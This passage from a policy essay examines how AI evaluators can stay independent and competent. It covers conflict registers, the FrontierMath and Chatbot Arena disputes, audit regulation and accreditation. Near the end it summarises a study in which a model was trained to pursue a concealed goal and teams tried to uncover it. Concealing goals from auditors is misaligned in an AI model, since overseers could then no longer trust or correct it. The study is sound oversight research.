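| Shared donors | Auditors avoid findings that would hurt a donor's investments | Disclosure; recusal if the donor influences the work |
| Staff moves | Secrets leak, or staff go easy on a future employer | Cooling-off period and limits on access to secrets |
| Committee seats | Members trade votes for contracts or lenient findings | Disclosure and recusal |

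A £500,000 contract hardly matters to a large accounting firm but might be half of a small evaluator's budget, so the register should give each developer's payments as a share of the auditor's income. It should count free access and computing credit as payments, valued at list price, because an evaluator that would otherwise have to buy them depends on them as much as on fees.

A ban on owning equity can be hard to follow, because former employees of a private AI company often can't sell their shares when they want to. Those who still hold shares should stay off audits of that company and of its direct competitors, since a bad report on a competitor could also make their shares more valuable. A firm that has consulted for a company still has a conflict if it sends a different team to do the audit, because it would be embarrassed if its auditors found that its consultants had designed a useless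 safeguard.

Auditors and developers should file their entries separately. If a developer lists a consulting contract that the auditor has left out, the body's staff can ask why. Staff should also decide how to handle each tie, since members who ruled on one another's conflicts could trade favours. Most entries can be public. Staff can keep private details, such as a spouse's job, confidential and publish only the resulting recusal.

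Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and tests models, already publishes something close to this. It lists donations of $70,000 or more and paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and others, though it may omit engagements under $30,000. It also discloses that it invests in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio.

The list gives no amounts for the paid work, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on any one developer. It also omits the donors' own investments. About $48 million of the roughly $50 million in itemised donations came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who has given Epoch $600,000. Someone comparing Epoch's scores for Anthropic and OpenAI should be able to find all of these ties in one place,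 even though they don't show that Epoch favours Anthropic.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch had to improve its disclosure after a dispute over FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems under confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or use common online editors. When Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024, many people, including some of the mathematicians, assumed that no AI company had seen the answers.

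OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the FrontierMath benchmark. It owned them and had access to most of the solutions, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. The previous record was 2 per cent, as the economist Paul Romer notes in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in its paper for "support in creating the benchmark", but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

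In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder or its access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming it. Epoch AI's later *What is Epoch?* (2025) instead says that Epoch disclosed OpenAI's role to contributors who explicitly asked.

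OpenAI would have had an advantage even if it had promised in writing not to train on the problems. A company that has the problems and answers can test dozens of experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raise the score. No other developer could do this with FrontierMath.

Epoch planned to guard against this with a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In his reply, Besiroglu described the set as if it already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it yet. OpenAI would own the 50 problems and see the questions, so it could still pay mathematicians to solve them.

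Gülen (2025) reported that the released version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, below OpenAI's best result. The gap shows how much a headline score can depend on settings the developer chooses. It is not good evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had let the model use far more computing power for its best result, the released version may have been different, and OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

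In June 2025 Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its FrontierMath results. Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access and name each benchmark's funders on release. Epoch could not undo the original contract, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems because of errors. Those errors may have distorted scores at least as much as the conflict of interest did.

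The most damaging part of Epoch's contract with OpenAI was the clause that let OpenAI control when Epoch could reveal the tie. A mixed body should refuse to recognise any test or audit done under a contract with such a clause. An evaluator could then tell a developer that the clause would make the work worthless to both of them.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A test can also favour some companies even when nobody has signed a secret contract. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. If one model leads another by *R* points, it should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*R*/400)) of their contests, or 64 per cent for a lead of 100 points.

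Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site to identify unreleased models that companies were testing under cover names. Meta had tested 27 such variants shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had tested 10. A company could see how each variant scored and publish only the best result.

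Reporting only the best score overstates performance even if all the variants are identical, because each score is based on a limited number of votes and so contains random error. If the standard error is 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical models will be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

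Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference could be noise. That is true, but a company that publishes its best score benefits from that noise. Arena's better argument was that the effect is small. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in. An 11-point lead means winning less than 52 per cent of contests, though it could still move a model up a place or two in a crowded part of the ranking.

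The study's simulation is less convincing. One passage puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, and another puts it at about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differed. It also argued that private testing benefits users by helping companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the company then releases the same model, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it would.

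The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 per cent. When they trained models themselves, raising Arena data from zero to 70 per cent of the training mix increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the result doesn't show how much the data would improve a model's place in the live ranking.

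Singh and colleagues had a conflict of interest too. Several worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and they began the study after finding that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than proprietary ones. They disclosed this. Arena added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, and that any provider could do the same.

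The study recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. Arena's plans did not include either measure. It said it would:

- state explicitly that all providers may test several variants before release;
- mark which models it had retired, since Singh and colleagues had counted 205 that it had quietly stopped showing, against 47 on the official list;
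- label a new model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

LMArena, as the site was then called, claimed in its published policy that anyone could audit the leaderboard using the data it released. But outsiders can't check for selective reporting if that data leaves out the unpublished scores.

Arena's financial ties have since grown. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and by June 2026 these sales were running at $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Its two lead investors also have stakes in AI developers: Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures has invested in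 OpenAI.

Arena says the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use. It has started an alignment ranking, with several OpenAI models near the top. The investments don't show that this ranking is biased, and the two lead investors' interests may partly offset each other. Still, a mixed body that wanted to use Arena's results should require Arena to disclose how much each ranked company pays it and to publish every score a paying company receives.

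### Staff moves and the KPMG leak

A register can record that an evaluator's employee has joined a developer, but not what confidential information the person took. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, had been doing badly in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, according to a 2019 SEC order whose facts KPMG admitted. In 2015 KPMG hired an official from the PCAOB's inspections staff, who brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year.

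A second PCAOB employee sent the new recruit more information and then joined KPMG as well. In 2016 a third, still at the regulator, leaked them the list of audits to be inspected that year. KPMG partners had colleagues go over the files of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. Early in 2017 the third employee leaked the next list and sent a CV, hoping for a job at KPMG. The scheme ended after a KPMG partner was told that one of her audits would be inspected, and she reported it. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million for the scheme and for cheating by staff on internal training tests.

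A one-year cooling-off period would have made the 2015 list nearly useless, since most of the inspections would have been over before the person who had it could start work at KPMG. But it would not have stopped the later leaks, which came from someone still at the regulator. An AI evaluator's held-out test questions are as useful to a developer as inspection lists were to KPMG, so the evaluator should also limit who can see them and log each time someone does. Employees who start talking to a developer about a job should have to report it and lose access to that developer's files at once. When someone who knows the questions leaves for a developer, the evaluator should replace the questions.

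People who move the other way, from a developer to an evaluator, may judge safeguards they built. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. For an engineer who worked on a safeguard, the restriction should last as long as the developer uses that safeguard.

### How far disclosure helps

AI evaluation reports have rarely disclosed even basic facts about conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports that developers and outside organisations published on frontier systems between 2023 and early 2025. It scored each one from 0 to 2 on how fully the report covered aspects of the evaluation, such as its limitations and the auditors' access. The integrity category covered how the auditors were chosen and paid, including any conflicts of interest.

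The average score for integrity was 0.15, the lowest of any category. Only 3 of the 20 reports disclosed anything about it, mostly about people recruited to provide a human comparison rather than the auditors. All three were developers' own reports. The seven by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero. Those evaluators may have had no conflicts, since an evaluator with nothing to declare would also score zero unless it said so in its report. Staufer and colleagues also found that only 8 of 21 governance frameworks, including laws and company policies, called for this information.

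A mixed body could fix this quickly by requiring every report to begin with a short statement of ties, even if it is only "none". But *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, suggests that disclosure can make advice worse. In its experiment, students guessed the value of coins in several jars. They saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers, who could examine the jars more closely, gave them suggestions.

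In one group, advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. In two others they earned more if the guess was high, and the experimenters told only one of those groups of guessers about this incentive. The averages were roughly as follows:

| Advisers earned more for | Did guessers know? | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses | No | $20 | $17 |
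| High guesses | Yes | $24 | $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. With disclosure, they earned less and their advisers earned more. Some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount what they said. Others may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

Unlike these students, professional evaluators have reputations to lose, run tests that other people can sometimes repeat, and can turn down a contract that creates a conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they had to disclose it. Disclosure rules should therefore apply before an evaluator signs a contract, while it can still refuse.

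A hospital that learns that a developer paid for a favourable report still cannot tell how much to discount it. When a conflict is serious, having an evaluator with no tie to the developer repeat the most important tests would be more useful than disclosing it.

### Strict rules and scarce evaluators

Banning conflicts of interest is more reliable than disclosing them, but a ban could exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues want both strong safeguards for independence and rapid growth in the number of auditors. These aims conflict in the short run because AI developers are an obvious place to recruit new auditors.

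The number of specialists available for an audit depends on whether a conflict-of-interest ban covers all developers or only the developer a specialist has ties to. Suppose a field has 40 qualified specialists, and 8 have recently worked for each of three developers, with no overlap. If the body bans anyone with a recent tie to any developer, it has 16 specialists left. If it bans them only from audits of their former employer, it has 32 for each developer. For a test that compares two of the developers, it should exclude people with ties to either, which leaves 24.

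The *Editorial standards and ethics* of Transformer, a publication that covers AI, bars a reporter with a significant conflict, such as a spouse who works for an AI company, from directly covering that company. The reporter may still write about its competitors if the article discloses the conflict. This rule lets a small newsroom keep working, but it is too lenient for an evaluator, because a harsh verdict on a competitor could benefit the spouse's employer.

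US rules for the auditors of listed companies are much stricter. An accounting firm can't own shares in a company it audits or design the company's accounting systems. If a member of the audit team becomes the company's finance chief, the firm generally can't audit it for a year. Such bans are practical in a large profession with standard qualifications, where a company can usually find another auditor.

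The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a problem closer to the one in AI. It relies on outside experts for advice on new drugs, and for some diseases many of the leading experts have worked with drug companies. The law allows an expert with a financial conflict to take part if the need for their expertise outweighs the conflict. In 2008 guidance, the FDA said it would generally exclude experts whose conflicting interests were worth more than $50,000, even if the law allowed a waiver.

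A mixed body for AI should probably combine firm bans with a few waivers. It should never waive the bans on holding shares in the audited developer or auditing one's own work. For other ties, it could grant a waiver when an audit needs a specialist, for instance to assess whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and no unconflicted one is available. The conflicted specialist could then advise on the test, but someone without ties to the developer would lead the audit and write the conclusions.

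The body should publish each waiver, limit it to one audit and explain whom it tried to find instead of the person with the conflict. It should also publish the total number of waivers each year. If that number doesn't fall, the body should spend some of its members' fees on training new evaluators.

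## Approving auditors and checking their work

An auditor with no ties to a developer can still do a bad job. It might prompt a model so poorly that a dangerous ability never appears, or rely on a grading program that counts harmful answers as refusals. Its report would look much like an accurate report on a safe model. Someone therefore has to confirm that the auditor is competent before the audit and check its work afterwards.

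### The chain of approval

Many industries do this through a chain of organisations, each checking the next. In AI, the most complete chain covers management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work:

1. A standards committee writes requirements for the audited firm. For AI management these are in ISO/IEC 42001.
2. A committee also writes requirements for the auditors. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to anyone who certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI.
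3. An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, applies those requirements to a certification company. Its assessors read the company's procedures, check its staff's qualifications and watch its auditors at work.
4. The certification company audits the developer and issues a certificate, normally for three years, with a shorter audit every year.
5. The accreditation body reassesses the certification company at least every two years and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. The certification company can do the same with a developer's certificate. The contents of the published ISO/IEC 42006, from ISO/IEC (2025), include suspension, withdrawal, complaints and appeals.

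Accreditation bodies in different countries also examine one another, so the chain of checks ends in peer review. European Union law allows only one accreditation body per country, which stops certification companies from choosing a lenient one. The United States has several competing accreditation bodies. A mixed-membership body that recognises accredited auditors should therefore name the accreditation bodies it trusts.

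ANAB accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that received its own accreditation the following May. ISO (2025) did not publish the AI-specific rules for certifiers until July 2025, so the first certifiers were accredited before anyone had settled what they needed to know about AI.

### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification company to identify and document threats to its impartiality, including those from its owners and sources of income. The company may not advise on the management systems it certifies. If it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that client. The people who did the audit can't decide whether to grant the certificate.

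ISO/IEC 17065 applies to certificates for products, processes and services, so it would suit a certificate for an AI system better. A certifier may not design, make or maintain the product it certifies, or advise on it. It must also have a mechanism for safeguarding its impartiality, usually a committee of interested parties in which no single interest predominates. If the certifier's managers ignore the committee's advice, the committee can take the matter outside the certifier, for instance to the accreditation body.

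That committee, a small body with mixed membership, has roughly the powers that developers should have over the approval of auditors. A developer that knows an auditor leaked a secret or misunderstood a system should be able to report it, but it doesn't need a vote on whether the auditor keeps its approval.

ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about consulting. Its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) bars certification companies from advising their clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. The companies also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if they call the work an "inspection" or "assessment". They can teach public courses that use only generic material, and can point out a weakness during an audit as long as they don't recommend a specific solution.

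The draft also sets separate knowledge requirements for staff who plan audits, staff who carry them out and staff who decide on certificates. The subjects include AI methods, the relevant law and the client's business. No one person has to know all of this, as long as the team does collectively. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, explains that a new certification market needs its own competence criteria.

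These rules would improve an audit of how a company manages AI, but they include little on how to test a model. A certifier could satisfy them even if nobody on its staff had ever tried to bypass a model's safeguards. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, suits evaluators better. It requires a laboratory to validate its methods, estimate the uncertainty of its results and compare its performance with that of other laboratories.

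### When accounting firms reviewed one another

From 1977 the large American accounting firms checked one another's work under a programme run by their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every three years each firm hired another to examine its quality controls and a sample of its audits. None of the largest firms ever failed a review. A Public Oversight Board, which the profession funded, monitored the programme.

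Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean opinion. Andersen announced the result in early January 2002, a month after its client Enron filed for bankruptcy. Days later Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. The review programme sent alleged audit failures to a separate committee, so the reviewers did not examine the audits most likely to show what was wrong with the firm, including Enron's.

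Reviewers also had reasons to be lenient. Only five large firms were left, so a firm that reviewed another would soon be reviewed by one of the other four, and a scandal at any of them would bring regulation to all five. Frontier AI evaluators are in a similar position, since there are few of them and their staff know one another.

Peer review still had some value. In *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (2005), Hilary and Lennox compared review results with later changes in accounting firms' client lists. Firms gained clients after a clean opinion and lost them after a critical one, which suggests that clients learned something from the reviews. Most of the variation came from small firms. Reviewers apparently found it easier to criticise a small practice than one of their four main rivals.

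### What independent inspection changed

Congress ended this arrangement for auditors of listed companies with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its budget. By law only two of the five may be accountants. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so an accounting firm can't threaten to withhold funding.

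The PCAOB inspects audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and those with fewer at least once every three years. Its inspectors review the files of selected audits and question the people who did them, but they don't repeat the audits. A serious finding means that the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been right.

*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They had worse records in reviews and inspections than the auditors that stayed, and were more likely to have avoided being checked. Their former clients then became more likely to get a warning from the new auditor that the company might not survive. The law changed many other things too, so these results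 can't all be attributed to inspection, but they are what one would expect if bad auditors left to avoid being caught.

Comparing countries gives better evidence on the effect of inspection itself. Foreign companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Those it could inspect issued more warnings about clients' survival and reported more weaknesses in their financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits, although the companies all faced the same American listing rules.

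*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) followed the same accounting firms over time. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on clients' controls and charged higher fees. The extra adverse opinions went to clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors, so the firm was not just becoming harsher with everyone.

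Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that outside inspection makes auditors more willing to give clients bad news, which is the behaviour an AI body most needs from evaluators.

Inspection has its critics. The PCAOB doesn't name the companies whose audits it faults, and its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes them within a year. Lennox and Pittman found in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) that clients had responded to the earlier peer reviews when choosing an auditor but did not seem to respond to the PCAOB's reports, which, unlike the peer reviews, give no overall opinion. Penalties have been rare. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted about 800 seriously defective audits by the Big Four firms up to 2019 and only 18 enforcement cases against them or their staff. Audit firms also have an incentive to obtain an inspector's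 plans in advance, as the leak to KPMG showed.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB is still separate from the firms it inspects, but it has become weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it in a larger bill, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired Ernst & Young partner, as Ho notes in *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board 'Back to Basics'*. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52 per cent, CFO Dive reports.

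The PCAOB also planned to close its office for investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In September it eased its standard on accounting firms' quality controls (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes in November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). Logothetis also wants inspectors to use firms' own internal assessments to decide where to look. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) quotes him calling this the "No. 1 priority" and reports that it could allow more inspections. Relying on these assessments would also let a firm influence which of its audits get attention.

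In August the PCAOB published much improved inspection results for the Big Four. Inspectors found serious faults in 8 per cent of the audits they examined in 2025, down from 20 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025.

George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the audits improved so much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that chance alone would produce the Big Four's improvement about once in 14,000 times. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, with Ernst & Young's last, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. Accounting firms can ask the board or the SEC to change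 a draft report, and Kramer suspects that one or more of them succeeded.

Kramer admits that this is speculation. The calculation rules out luck only if inspectors chose audits the same way in both years, and they choose many audits because they are risky. A selection of easier audits would lower the rate even if neither the auditors nor the inspectors had changed. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret.

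Falling fault rates can also lead to cuts in the inspector's budget. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, an official argued that if more faults had justified a bigger budget, fewer should justify a smaller one. An inspector with less money will probably find fewer faults, which would then support another cut.

An AI evaluation body could avoid some of this by publishing how it selects assessments for checking, how many faults its staff proposed and how many of those the board removed. It should also fix its checking budget several years in advance.

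### How many assessments to repeat

AI evaluators' work is in one way easier to check than accountants', because a second evaluator can run many of the same tests on the same model. Repeating everything would double the cost, so the body has to choose a sample. Suppose evaluators complete 40 assessments in a year and 4 are flawed. If the body repeats *n* of them, chosen at random, the chance that it picks none of the flawed ones is

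C(36, *n*) / C(40, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For *n* = 4 this is (36 × 35 × 34 × 33) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 64 per cent. The table also shows what happens if the second evaluator recognises only half of the flawed assessments it repeats, which may be realistic for difficult tests.

| Assessments repeated | Chance of finding no flaw, if every repeat is reliable | Chance of finding no flaw, if a repeat catches half |
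|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 81% |
| 12 | 22% | 52% |
| 21 | 4% | 29% |
| 40 | 0% | 6% |

A clean result from four repeats therefore means very little. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one flawed assessment, the body would have to repeat 21, more than half. The PCAOB can check a much smaller share because there are so many audits. It examined 64 at each of the Big Four. Even if only 8 per cent of a firm's audits were flawed, a random sample of 64 would miss them all about one time in 200.

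Few outside assessments of frontier models take place each year, so an AI body can't rely on small samples. Repeating four assessments a year for three years would lower the chance of finding nothing from 64 to 27 per cent, but by then evaluators would probably have replaced the tests and many of the people who ran them.

It would usually be better to repeat part of every assessment than the whole of a few, because this is more likely to catch faults that affect many tests, which matter most. Suppose each of the 40 assessments contains ten tests of equal cost. Repeating all ten tests in four assessments costs the same as repeating one randomly chosen test in each of the 40. If one in ten tests is bad in each of the four flawed assessments, the second method has a 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, chance of missing all four, about the same as the first. But if half of the tests in each are bad, perhaps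 because of a fault in the grading program, that chance falls to 0.5⁴, or 6 per cent.

In practice this would cost somewhat more, because each developer has to reopen access to its model. The developer also has to keep the exact version that the auditor tested, and the auditor has to keep its prompts, settings and transcripts. The body should make both a condition of recognising an assessment. The most consequential assessments, such as those used to rule out that a model could help someone make biological weapons, should be repeated in full every time.

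A repeated test can give a different result even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose two competent evaluators each test a model 300 times, and the model fails once in 100 tries on average. There is roughly a 9 per cent chance that one evaluator will see a failure and the other won't. Before repeating a test, the body should therefore specify how large a difference would lead to an investigation. Tests by human experts are harder to repeat, because a different expert will try different attacks. A reviewer can instead check the record of what the experts tried, as PCAOB inspectors check audit files.

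Random checks can also deter bad work. To do so when one assessment in ten is fully repeated, the penalty has to be more than ten times what the auditor saved by skipping tests. Losing its approval would cost a small evaluator more than that, but losing its AI business might barely affect a very large accounting firm.

### Who could approve AI evaluators now

The most developed candidate outside the ISO system is AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. AIUC updates the standard every quarter. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint certification in October. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's report on a company's controls over security and confidentiality. Desai adds that the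 certification includes quarterly technical tests of agents. It is being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

Auditors already need approval to assess companies against AIUC-1. Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, was the first to get it. Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation. Provisional accreditation is a good idea in a new field if full accreditation depends on how well the auditor has done its first assessments.

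AIUC combines roles that the ISO chain separates. It publishes the standard and describes its business as certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. The insurance could help, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to want strict tests. But an insurer can also protect itself by excluding the worst risks from its policies, and a company that sells certificates gains when more customers pass.

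The consortium that helps shape AIUC-1 also has a mixed membership. KPMG has had one of its own AI systems certified under the standard and is joining the consortium, which has more than 250 security executives. AIUC's co-founder also spoke of "a broader assurance relationship", so KPMG could become an audited firm, a standard-setter and an auditor under the same scheme. This needn't lead to bad decisions, but AIUC should at least publish who in the consortium proposes each change, and should let someone else approve auditors.

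The AICPA's involvement brings back peer review, which the profession still uses for work that the PCAOB doesn't oversee. The AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Accountants can check whether a colleague kept proper records, but they would need outside help to judge whether the colleague had tested an AI agent properly.

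Auditors founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors in 2023. IAPP reported at the time that the association planned to offer training and eventually certification standards, and to investigate members who broke its rules. Its leading members included the heads of Eticas and BABL AI, which both sell audits. They know the work well, and because no developer runs the association, it could set requirements that developers dislike. But an association that depends on its members' fees will find it hard to expel them, and its members benefit if few newcomers qualify.

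National AI institutes have the strongest claim to neutrality. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It has published guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, but the guidance is not an approval scheme. The institutes could approve evaluators jointly, so that an evaluator approved in Seoul would also be acceptable in London. But approval would then depend on several governments, and a government could press its institute to remove an evaluator that had embarrassed a national company.

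The Standards Authority for Frontier AI also plans to certify auditors, and the Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would accredit them. Of the existing candidates, the network is the best choice to decide who may test for dangerous capabilities, because its members don't sell audits or build models. The accreditation bodies can handle audits of management systems, which they already understand.

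### Competence when methods are unsettled

Accountants can be examined on rules that will still apply next year, but AI evaluators have no such rules, so an approval body can most easily check whether they work carefully. Under the network's guidance, evaluators define what they are measuring before they begin, compare automatic grading with human judgements on a sample, and record every change to their prompts. An assessor can check all of this without knowing which test is best.

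The guidance helps much less with the tests that matter most for frontier models. It covers automated tests, mostly of what a model can do, and leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave. An evaluator could therefore follow the guidance fully and still be unable to tell whether an agent would deceive its user. The institutes chose automated tests partly because new evaluators will probably start with them.

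A practical examination would help the approval body judge evaluators. It could give them a model with a hidden fault and see who finds it. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams, which could examine the model's weights and training data, found the goal. The fourth team had only an ordinary customer's access and failed to find it.

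The result also shows that such an examination partly measures access, so every candidate should have the access it would get in a real assessment. The body would need new faults each time, since candidates will talk to one another. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises naturally, but finding one is still better evidence of skill than a certificate of attendance.

Approval should also be specific to the kind of test. A team that is good at finding software vulnerabilities may know nothing about biological viruses, and accountants may be better than either kind of specialist at checking whether a developer followed its own procedures. Desai similarly notes that technical evaluators understand attacks and model behaviour, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone for everything. The body could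 approve an evaluator for named kinds of test and let each approval lapse after a year unless the evaluator passes again.

### Whether approval favours incumbents

Accounting firms are keen to do this work. The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart consider their profession ideally placed for it, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* describes how Ernst & Young has been adapting its existing types of report to AI systems. These firms have long experience of independence rules and written evidence, so they would benefit if approval depended mainly on those.

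Paperwork costs small evaluators proportionately more. If getting and keeping approval costs £100,000 a year, that is 5 per cent of income for an evaluator that earns £2 million and 0.01 per cent for a firm that earns £1 billion. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 could burden them more, because it requires insurance cover in proportion to the revenue of the clients a certifier examines. A non-profit with 30 staff could hardly buy enough to certify Google. If a body copied this rule for model evaluations, it would exclude many of the organisations that know most about frontier models.

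Some small auditors ought to leave the market. In accounting, DeFond and Lennox found that the small auditors that left were worse on average than those that stayed. But losing small evaluators would do more damage in AI than in accounting, because expertise in testing frontier models is concentrated in young, small organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

Large auditors are also hard to discipline when there are only a few of them. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the Big Four audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the value of the American stock market. Since Andersen's collapse, a regulator considering closing another large firm has had to ask who would take over its clients. An AI body with three approved evaluators would face the same problem, and the evaluators would know that it could not easily remove one of them.

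The body can keep the market open to small evaluators by paying their approval costs from members' fees and buying group insurance for everyone. It can also let a small technical team work under a larger firm that handles the records, as long as the team signs its own findings and the larger firm can't change them. The practical examination should stay just as hard, and no evaluator that can't find a planted fault should be approved, whether it is a small team or a large accounting firm.

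## Choosing and paying the auditor for each assessment

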